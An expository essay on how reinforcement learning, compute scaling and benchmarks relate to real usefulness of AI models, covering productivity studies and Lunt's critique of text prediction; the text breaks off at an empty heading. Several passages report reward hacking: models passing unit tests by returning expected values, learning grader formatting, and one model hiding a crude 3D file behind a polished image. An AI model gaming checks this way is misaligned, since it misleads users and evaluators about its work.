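Nobody knows exactly which skills pretraining covered in public models. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own 100-million-parameter models on artificial arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 steps. They counted a problem as solved only if every step was right. On problems of 2 to 10 steps, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 steps, which the base model could solve only occasionally,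 raised pass@128 on those and on still longer problems, by up to 42%. Training on problems well inside or well beyond the model's range didn't produce such gains.

The model also needed some exposure to a context during pretraining. When 1% of the pretraining data consisted of simple problems in a new context, such as a school instead of a zoo, reinforcement learning could extend the skill to hard problems in that context. It failed to do so when the share was 0.1% or zero.

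Other controlled experiments suggest that reinforcement learning is better at extending a skill the model already has than at creating a new one. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen examples of two sub-problems chained together learned through reinforcement learning to handle chains of three to five. Models that had seen only the separate sub-problems didn't improve, though the paper notes that in another study models did learn to combine skills without such examples. *OMEGA* (2025) reports strong gains from reinforcement learning on isolated mathematical skills, but accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a new strategy.

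Results for larger public models are also mixed. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems. In most cases, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell. On BoxNet, a task that the base model rarely solved, both rose, pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model. But 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question, though 16 answers are too few to show that the base model would never use that strategy.

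Reinforcement learning might add more ability when a model can use tools. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent with a search engine must first find the director and then search for that person. If it can search only once per attempt, more attempts won't help. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 questions that needed two searches, then gave the base and trained models 64 attempts at each test question.

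| 100 test questions of each type | Base model solves | Trained model solves | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

The result in the last row, which Zhai and colleagues call a substantial expansion, is a net gain of four questions, with five gained and one lost. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least five of six changes would be gains about one time in nine. The two search tasks together had ten gains and two losses, which is harder to attribute to chance. But Zhai and colleagues trace the improvement to strategies the base model already had.

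The dispute depends partly on what counts as an ability. A language model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it could solve almost any problem. In practice, it is useful only if it succeeds within the number of attempts a user can make. Suppose that training raises the reliability of each step from 90% to 99%. On a task with 100 steps, the chance of success rises from 0.003% to 37%, and the average number of attempts needed falls from about 38,000 to fewer than three. This improvement could be described as just higher reliability on each step or, by someone who needs the whole task done, as a new ability. The experiments above mostly used short problems, small models and modest amounts of training, so they are weak evidence about the limits of the largest systems.

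### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how performance rises with reinforcement-learning compute. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour), mostly on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Their formula is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

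R(C) is the average success rate on held-out problems after compute C, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. In their longest run, B was 1.70, which gives these values:

| Compute relative to C_mid | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% |
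| 0.5 | 24% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 5 | 94% |
| 10 | 98% |

Pretraining improves slowly over many orders of magnitude of compute, whereas reinforcement learning makes nearly all of its gain within a hundredfold range. As performance nears its ceiling, ten times the compute shrinks the remaining gap about fiftyfold. In pretraining, the same increase removes only about a third of the reducible loss.

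The longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the first half of the run, which gave a predicted ceiling of 0.645, and the second half followed the curve closely. A power law fitted to the same data gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem every time. When the researchers left out more of the early data, the power law's ceiling dropped to 0.74, while the S-shaped curve still gave 0.645.

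A is the ceiling for one model, one method and one set of problems, which the model went through repeatedly. Several changes raised it. Computing the network's last layer at higher precision lifted the ceiling of an early version of the method from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write longer reasoning slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. A larger base model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the small model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Pretraining and reinforcement learning therefore complement each other. Larsen and colleagues may be right that existing base models are good enough for post-training to go much further, but that would require a high ceiling on tasks far from the school and competition mathematics on which researchers have measured it.

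The curve also predicts success only on problems like those in training. Khatri and colleagues saw similar improvement on AIME, an American mathematics competition, but they leave open whether this holds more generally. Cheng and colleagues tried to predict later performance from early training and found that the reliability of their forecasts varied with the training mixture and the subject tested.

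Early increases in reinforcement-learning compute added little to total training compute because the starting point was low. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, one of the first openly documented reasoning models, used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. A tenfold increase would bring that to 37.5%, and a second would bring it to 375%. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between two successive reasoning models, o1 and o3. Few such increases are possible before reinforcement learning accounts for most of a model's training compute.

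### Paying for each answer

A developer can also spend compute after training, by having the model reason for longer or make more attempts. Scores often rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of this inference compute. For repeated attempts, this pattern can arise from the spread of problem difficulty. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt needs about 1/p attempts to solve it. If the problems on a test are spread evenly over orders of magnitude of difficulty, each tenfold increase in attempts lets the model solve about the same number of additional problems. The table assumes a test with equal numbers of problems that the model solves once in 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts.

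| Attempts per problem | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 91% |

After the first step, each row scores about 25 points higher than the one before and costs ten times as much. If an attempt costs one cent, the model reaches 43% at $1 per problem and 91% at $100. Toby Ord's complaint about pretraining, that steady gains require repeatedly multiplying the resources, also applies here.

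On the 29 problems that reinforcement learning had fixed in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the returns from extra attempts diminished sooner. The base model solved 23.5% with one attempt, 60% with 4, 91% with 16 and all of them with 64. The researchers had selected problems that the trained model could solve, so the set probably contained none that would take the base model thousands of attempts.

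The complaint about cost has two replies. First, a user can choose how much to spend on each question, and $100 is a good price for the solution to an open research problem, though not for a recipe. Second, reinforcement learning can move part of the expense into training. Suppose a $1 million training run lets a model do in one attempt what used to take 16 attempts at one cent each. The run saves 15 cents per question and pays for itself after about 7 million questions, which a popular product would soon receive. Yue and colleagues found plenty of room to improve success on a single attempt. With all six algorithms they compared, the trained model's success rate on one attempt was more than 40 points below the base model's success rate with 256 attempts.

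More attempts help only if there is a way to identify the right answer among them. The pass@256 metric counts a problem as solved even if only one of 256 answers is right. Unit tests or a proof verifier can pick out that answer, but for an essay or a business plan the developer needs a judge, and the only affordable one is often another model.

### When the score becomes the target

A reward model's score, like the loss, is a proxy for what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a developer optimises a language model too hard for that score. Asking people about every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences and optimised a language model against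 each. They could then compare the score the language model was optimised for with the larger model's "gold" score, which represented true quality.

They used two methods. One was reinforcement learning. In the other, best-of-n, the model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. They tracked how far each method had moved the model's answers from the original distribution, using the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. With d for this distance, the gold score followed

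best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

where α and β are fitted constants. In both formulas, quality rises, peaks and then falls. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so a worked case needs only the constants. The table uses invented values, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, and assumes that the measured reward simply equals d, in line with the roughly linear rise that Gao and colleagues observed.

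| Answers to choose from | Measured reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.30 |

Quality peaks at about 150 answers. Beyond that, more compute makes the answers worse, although a developer who sees only the middle column would think scaling was working. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as this range, where raising the measured reward lowers the true reward.

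For quality to fall, the highest-scoring answers must have something that the reward model overrates. For instance, a reward model that learned from ordinary answers to associate length with quality might give its top score to an absurdly long answer. Simple noise can't explain the fall. If the measured score were true quality plus a random error with a bell-shaped distribution, picking the highest score would partly select for luck, but average quality would still rise.

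A better reward model delays the decline in true quality. Gao and colleagues found that true quality reached a higher level when reward models were larger or trained on more human comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Developers can therefore reduce the problem by putting more compute and data into the reward model. Training directly on human preferences without a separate reward model doesn't remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same formula describes these methods well, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality.

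Programs that check answers are harder to fool, but they too test only part of what matters. A program can pass a unit test by returning the values that the test expects, without doing the calculation. In mathematics, a checker that compares only final answers also rewards faulty reasoning that reaches the right number. Yue and colleagues inspected the six hardest AIME problems that their trained model had solved, and for two of them, none of the model's correct answers rested on correct reasoning. Zhang and colleagues reduced such exploitation in their artificial problems by also scoring the intermediate steps. They could do this because they had generated every problem from a known sequence of operations.

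A model can also raise its score by learning the grader's formatting rules. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports that short training mostly taught the model these rules. Training for 2,000 more steps improved its mathematics, raising accuracy under a lenient grader from 30.0% to 40.8%. That gain was much smaller than the one from formatting, so the strict score alone would have greatly overstated the improvement in reasoning.

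### Work that nobody can check

Reinforcement learning can favour a better answer only if the judge can tell that it is better. A proof verifier can confirm a correct proof that no human has found, so a model trained against one could in principle go far beyond the best mathematicians. No comparable check exists for a legal strategy or a plan for a ten-year research programme. If a sound plan and a merely persuasive one get the same score, training won't favour the sound one. Models can still surpass their judges' own work, because judging is often easier than producing, but more training compute can't remove the limit set by the judges' ability to tell better answers from worse ones.

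Developers could get around the limit if abilities learned on checkable problems carried over to other work, or if models trained on such problems could help build better judges. The evidence for transfer is mixed. InstructGPT learned to follow instructions about code and in languages other than English, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. But the search training used by Zhai and colleagues left the number of mathematics problems the model could solve unchanged at 84. When Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse.

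Cheng and colleagues offer a simplified model of how this can happen. In it, a language model chooses a strategy and then carries it out, and training on mathematics removes the strategies that mathematics doesn't reward while keeping the rest in the same proportions to one another. Suppose that on some other task a base model would use algebra 50% of the time, exhaustive search 30% and elimination 20%, and that mathematics training keeps only algebra and search. The share of search rises to 30/80, or 37.5%, so the model improves if the task calls for search. It gets worse if the task calls for elimination, which it no longer uses. A base model with a different mix of strategies may respond in the opposite way.

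The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites experiments in which reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved or improved other abilities more reliably than fine-tuning on examples did. It also cites evidence that reasoning learned from checkable rewards helps much less with general question answering than with checkable problems. It attributes many of the apparent contradictions to how well the base model already suited the task.

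## Do higher test scores mean more useful work?

GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, scored 70.9% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, two benchmarks of professional work. GDPval is OpenAI's collection of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) describes it with sample tasks. The score is the share of tasks on which experts judge the model's output to be at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 real freelance projects. Its score is the share of projects on which a reasonable client would accept the model's work as readily as the freelancer's.

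Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes much of the gap between the two scores to the instructions. GDPval gives the model a detailed specification, while the Remote Labor Index uses the briefs from real freelance jobs, which leave out many details. The freelance projects also call for animations, architectural drawings and 3D models, which GPT-5.2 was weak at producing. Both tests were meant to measure economically valuable work, so someone who knew only one of the scores could have badly misjudged how useful the model was.

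### What a test leaves out

A model's test score can rise without any gain in ability if the test questions and answers were in its training text. If a model remembers the answers to a fifth of the questions and can solve half of the rest, it will score 60% rather than 50%. A larger model can memorise more of its training text, so more compute may also raise scores in this way. Huang and colleagues dropped Alibaba's Qwen models from one comparison because they suspected such a leak. To guard against leaks, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* has published only 10 of its 240 projects.

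Errors in a test's answer key also distort scores. If 10% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly scores 90%, and a model that scores 95% has probably learned some of the wrong answers.

Even a test with no leaks or errors covers only part of a job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third benchmark, APEX-Agents. They expect models with higher scores to be more useful in practice, but the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a model could excel at them and still be unable to take over a profession. Most jobs also require finding out what the client wants and noticing when a request makes no sense. Even the Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that involve direct contact with the client.

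Someone also has to check the work. Suppose a task takes h hours by hand, the model succeeds with probability p, and briefing the model and checking its answer take c hours. If a failed attempt is worthless and the check catches every failure, trying the model first saves time when

c + (1 − p) × h < h, that is, when p > c/h

If a task takes a person an hour, and briefing the model and checking its work takes 15 minutes, the model must succeed more than 25% of the time to save time on average. If briefing and checking take 45 minutes, it must succeed more than 75% of the time. Raising the success rate from 30% to 60% therefore makes the model more useful in the first case, but using it in the second still wastes time.

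A model with a higher overall score may need more checking. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked first on a broad index of intelligence but had a hallucination rate of 50% on a test of factual knowledge, 14 percentage points higher than that of an earlier Opus model.

### How long a task can a model complete?

METR's time horizon comes closer to measuring useful work than most test scores do, because it expresses ability as a length of working time. METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each takes a skilled human. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which can be written as

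P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/H)^b)

P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a human t hours, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the chance is 50%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the chance on the same curve is 80%.

The table applies this to a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. It uses an invented slope that makes the 80% horizon a fifth as long.

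| Success rate the user needs | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 12 minutes |
| 95% | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 5 minutes |

The first row may be enough for a user who can easily check the result. Someone who wants to hand over the work without checking the result needs one of the last two rows, which depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated the 50% horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though it later lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026 it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. To locate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than it, including many that the model fails. If a model completes nearly every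 task, its horizon is beyond the longest tasks, and small changes in the fit can change the estimate a lot.

The method also assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for models. But the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* finds that on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, success rates stay flat or rise slightly as the time a professional needed increases. In minutes, models can finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly. A 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks therefore doesn't mean that a model can do half of all office work that takes two days.

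### The latest scores on paid work

The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and had a median price of $200. When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of them (about 6) to a client's standard. The work was of poor quality in 45.6% of the failures and incomplete in 35.7%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had completed 15.8%, or about 38 projects. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* give 16.1%, based on the 218 projects evaluators had scored by then. The July leaderboard has no scores for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

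Better models weren't the only cause of the increase. The first agents could spend up to $30 per project. For the new tests, the Center for AI Safety raised the limit to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and gave the models better software for operating a computer. It also added a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved one or the money ran out. The center hasn't yet measured how much difference the extra spending made.

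At these success rates, trying the model can take more time or money than it saves. By the formula above, a client with a median project and a model that succeeds 15.8% of the time saves time only if briefing and checking take less than 1.8 hours. At 2.5%, the limit was 17 minutes. A 15.8% chance of avoiding a $200 fee is worth about $32, much less than Fable 5's maximum budget, though many projects may cost less than the maximum and a failed attempt may still contain something useful. The leaderboard's measure of savings leaves out these losses because it counts a failed project as a saving of zero and ignores the cost of the attempt.

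The Center for AI Safety also tried to automate the checking. It built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models, for which the judge's average matched the human one of about 3%. On newer models it was far too generous:

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. It overrated the new ones because checking a project requires inspecting the files in professional software, which current agents do badly. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model and used an image generator to make an attractive picture of the room. Only someone who opened the 3D file would have noticed how crude the model was. A company that used such a judge to decide whether to replace its freelancers would think the models were two or three times as good as they are.

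Scores on GDPval were much higher from the start. Raters judged Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the professional's on 47% of tasks, and GPT-5.2 then raised the best score to 70.9%. Newer models don't always do better. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own version of the test, rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which means Astra would win about 44% of direct comparisons. Yet Astra scored 69% on a test of automated business workflows, compared with 60% for Sol. Astra may have rated lower on GDPval because it put less work into each document, taking 24 turns per task compared with Sol's 45.

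### Does more compute save workers time?

Two randomised experiments by the economist Ali Merali connect training compute directly to people's work. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), 300 professional translators translated short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, either alone or with one of 13 language models. Three experienced translators graded the results. In the second experiment (Merali, 2025), reported under the same main title, more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers were given tasks such as revising a report, analysing an experiment or making slides.

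| | Translators | Consultants, analysts and managers |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a task | 10 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time saved per tenfold increase in compute | 12.3% | about 6% |
| Gain in grade per tenfold increase (7-point scale) | 0.25 | none on analytical tasks |
| Time saved per year of model progress | – | 8% |

Models trained with more compute made the translators faster and better, and the translators' earnings per minute rose by 16.1% with each tenfold increase in compute. The gains went mostly to slower translators, who saved 21.1% of their time per tenfold increase, while faster ones saved 4.9%. Returns also diminished sharply. Merali estimates that a model trained with about a hundredth of the compute used for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the largest model, would have provided 55% of its benefit. If every tenfold increase kept saving 12.3% of a translator's time, halving that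 time would take about 190,000 times the compute.

The second experiment tries to separate compute from better methods. Merali estimates that a year of progress reduced task time by 8.3%, and that the yearly growth in compute, about sixfold, accounts for 4.8 points of this. He attributes the rest to methods and data and reports a split of 56% to 44%. (His own rounded figures give 58% to 42%.)

That split is very uncertain. The estimate for compute has a p-value of about 0.31 and a 95% interval from roughly 16% less time to 6% more per tenfold increase in compute. It also appears to come from a separate regression that doesn't hold release date constant. Since models with more compute tend to be newer, the estimate may include some of the effect of better methods. Merali also coded workers without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, so the 8% a year may partly measure the benefit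 of having any AI.

Merali's clearest result is that more compute improved the work models did alone but not the work people did with them. When the models did the analytical tasks by themselves, their average grade rose by about half a point with each tenfold increase in compute. The best ones scored above 6 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for people working alone. But people who worked with a model scored about 4.3 whichever one they had. They improved the drafts of weak models and made those of the strongest ones worse. A grade of 5 or more would have earned them a bonus, so many of them evidently couldn't tell that the draft was already better than anything they would write.

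All the models in these experiments are now old. The participants also used them in a plain chat window with almost no access to other software, which probably explains why the time savings on tasks that required several tools were too small to distinguish from zero. Today's agents can open spreadsheets themselves. It is harder to guess whether people still make a strong model's work worse, since that depends on the people as much as on the model.

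### Experienced programmers

METR tested AI tools on real software projects in the first half of 2025. According to Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 programmers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI. Most programmers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

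Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and Davison reports in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that they still thought afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. This mismatch is a good reason to distrust self-reported productivity figures.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of an hour on METR's own tasks, but it didn't save these programmers time. They knew their projects very well, and a contribution to a mature project has to fit code and conventions that no test set includes.

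The result probably no longer holds. METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten who had taken part in the first trial, tasks now took 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more). Among the 47 new participants, tasks took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzes the data and estimates a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the programmers had expected AI to help a lot.

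METR considers its new figures unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers refused to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, so the keenest users stayed away. Lower pay may explain some of the refusals, since METR had paid $150 an hour in the first trial. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One participant avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Some also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to say how long each task had taken. The refusals suggest that programmers find AI valuable, although the first trial showed that they can be wrong about how much time it saves.

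### More code, few more releases

Larger studies of programmers at work count what they produce instead of timing them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows 802 developers at a company that told its staff to double their output with AI. It counts pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues review before accepting. Pull requests per developer rose to 2.09 times the baseline, but they took ten months to come close to doubling, and the company's order itself had little effect. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and then kept growing with experience.

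The study estimates a gain of 1.5 times at the level of use it observed, after adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. This is the more careful estimate, but the adjustment could also remove some of the benefit of better models, since everyone at the company would have received a new model at about the same time.

Reviewers couldn't keep up with about twice as many pull requests each. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. So the number of pull requests doubled while the company knew less about whether each change was any good. Developers can also raise the number by splitting the same work into smaller pull requests.

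*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the effects of AI tools from code to finished products. It used data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, including records of their AI use, to compare developers who adopted a tool with similar ones who hadn't. Autocomplete increased commits (saved changes to the code) by 40%. Agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and agents that work independently brought it to 180%.

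The effect of AI on software development shrank at every later stage. According to MIT Sloan, developers with AI started 50% more projects and made 30% more releases than those without. LeadDev reports increases of 741% in lines of code, 65% in pull requests and only 20% in releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but app use did not increase.

The study compares developers who chose to adopt AI with others who didn't. Developers about to start a big project have more reason to adopt a new tool, so some of the measured gain may come from the project rather than the tool. Matching reduces this bias but can't remove it. Each generation of tools also combined newer models with better software around them, so the 180% figure doesn't measure how much of the gain came from training compute.

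### Where the extra work goes

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that neither can easily replace the other. A standard formula from economics shows what that implies. If coding (X) and all the remaining human work (H) have equal weight, output is

Y = (½ × X^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

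The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. The equal weights are an assumption made here for simplicity. If H stays at 1 and only the coding grows, the formula gives:

| Coding | Total output |
|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.14 times |
| 2.4 times | 1.23 times |
| 2.8 times | 1.24 times |
| Unlimited | 1.26 times |

When coding rises to 2.8 times its old level, as in the study, output rises by about a quarter, close to the measured 20% to 30%. After that, better coding models could add almost nothing. If coding had 70% of the weight, output could rise by at most 49%. It could rise much further only if AI also took over testing, reviewing and deciding what to build, or if companies hired more people for that work.

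The gap between commits and releases could also come from slow adoption. Factories, offices and software teams need time to reorganise around a new tool. At the company with the order to double its output, for example, gains came with months of practice. If slow adoption is the cause, releases should catch up with commits over the next few years, even if models stop improving. Under the bottleneck explanation, the gap would stay until something eased the load on the people who do the remaining work.

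Neither explanation fully accounts for the apps, which were finished and released, yet total usage didn't rise. Perhaps many of them weren't worth using. But total usage can understate their value, because people have limited time to spend on their phones. A better app may take users from a worse one without changing the total, and an app written for a single small business can be very valuable with three users.

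Most of these studies ended before the strongest current models came out. From August to October 2026, METR investigated Anthropic, where staff use models that nobody outside the company has. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in compute wasn't the reason. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though with a lot of uncertainty.

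If that is right, AI is doing very useful work in at least one company, and bottlenecks slow that work less there than in the wider software industry. But METR measured the acceleration partly with Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, which covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. Before the report came out, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

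## Is predicting text the wrong objective for superintelligence?

Taylor Lunt's *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2025, argues against expecting better and better prediction to lead eventually to superintelligence. In *Halfhaven Digest #4*, Lunt (2025) calls language models and self-supervised learning as a whole a dead end.

### The case against prediction

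Self-supervised training rewards a model for learning every pattern that makes its text easier to predict, and most patterns in most text are useless to the people who will use the model. Lunt grants that models generalise rather than just memorise, but he says they do so indiscriminately. His example is a model that learns chess by predicting the next move in every recorded game. It would learn to play both well and badly, and to play whichever openings were fashionable in the decade of the game. He puts the recorded games at several gigabytes and Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, at 3 to 4 megabytes. By that measure, the winning strategy is about a thousandth of what the model would be trained to learn.

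With a fixed amount of compute, such a model would therefore be weaker at what people care about than one that learned selectively. Lunt gives the example of a seven-year-old, who learns from an addition problem but ignores a calculus problem. He wants "specializable" intelligence, which starts with a few basics and judges what else is worth learning as it goes. Evolution gave humans that judgement, and he doesn't know a way to produce it with less compute. He expects any system with this judgement to have a higher loss than ordinary language models, so researchers who judge systems by loss would discard it.

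Lunt is right about what the objective rewards, but a model can still learn something useful from text that nobody wants to imitate. To predict a weak player's next move from a written record of the game, a model has to work out where the pieces stand and which moves the rules allow, and a strong player needs to know both.

The comparison of file sizes is less convincing, because Stockfish's file doesn't contain all of its skill. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, explain that the strongest engines combine a fast evaluation of positions with a search through many possible sequences of moves. They held a tournament that included two engines with and without this search:

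| Engine | Rating, evaluation network only | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |

A 400-point lead means the stronger side can expect to score about 91%, so search accounts for much of an engine's strength. Search replaces stored knowledge with computation during the game. The largest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained to play without search has 270 million parameters. At two bytes each, these would fill 540 megabytes, more than 100 times Lunt's figure for Stockfish, yet the network plays worse than Stockfish.

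The size of the training text is also a poor guide to how much a model stores. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess models with 50 million parameters (about 100 megabytes) on selections from roughly a billion games. At a few hundred characters per game, the full collection would fill hundreds of gigabytes. A model that small can't memorise its games, so it has to learn regularities that many of them share.

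Lunt also relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which he takes to mean that a model can improve on one class of problems only by getting worse at another. The theorem concerns the average over all possible problems, with every conceivable one counted equally. Suppose a learner has seen the digits 0, 1, 0, 1 and must predict the next two. One learner continues the pattern and another predicts the opposite:

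| What actually follows | Prediction 0, 1 | Prediction 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 2 right | 0 right |
| 0, 0 | 1 right | 1 right |
| 1, 1 | 1 right | 1 right |
| 1, 0 | 0 right | 2 right |
| Total | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

They tie only because the table gives equal weight to worlds where the pattern continues and worlds where it reverses. Real problems share many regularities, so a learner can get better at chess, law and chemistry together, and do worse only on patternless problems that nobody has. The theorem doesn't involve compute, and it applies to every learner, including the human brain and any specializable intelligence, so it can't be a reason to prefer either of those to a language model.

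Chess offers some support for the remaining claim, an empirical one about fixed budgets. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model from OpenAI, reached a rating of 1,755 against other programs on the chess website Lichess. The smallest chess model that Ruoss and colleagues trained reached 2,054 with just 9 million parameters, while GPT-3 had 175 billion. A specialist can evidently play better than a much larger generalist. But this shows only that generality takes a lot more compute, and Lunt needs the stronger claim that no feasible amount will be enough.

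A commenter on the essay objected that AI systems train on so much more data than a human sees that even a learner hundreds of times less efficient could end up knowing more about the world. Lunt agreed that enough data and compute could make up for the inefficiency. He suspects that this will be very difficult, but acknowledges that he can't prove it.

They also disagreed about using a small model to judge a larger one. The commenter pointed out that finding an error in a proof is often much easier than writing a correct one, so a weak judge could still teach a stronger student. Lunt accepted this for specific, objective checks, but not for judging whether an answer is good in general. He also doubted the commenter's suggestion that a weaker model could check whether a stronger one's idea matches the idea in the real text. He wrote that in the long run this would be like having a kindergartner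 grade a high-school math test, even with the answer key.

When the commenter mentioned that language models could solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, Lunt replied that nobody knows what similar problems the training text contained. He would rather test models on newly invented games. He was unsure whether to take Tier 4 of the FrontierMath benchmark more seriously, because its problems are very hard and very unlikely to resemble anything in the training text. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of Tier 4 and that Epoch AI had declared it saturated. Astra's training included a lot of reinforcement learning, so its score doesn't show that prediction is enough, but the score does make it harder to argue that a system built on a text predictor must fail at hard, unfamiliar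 problems.

### What a perfect predictor would do

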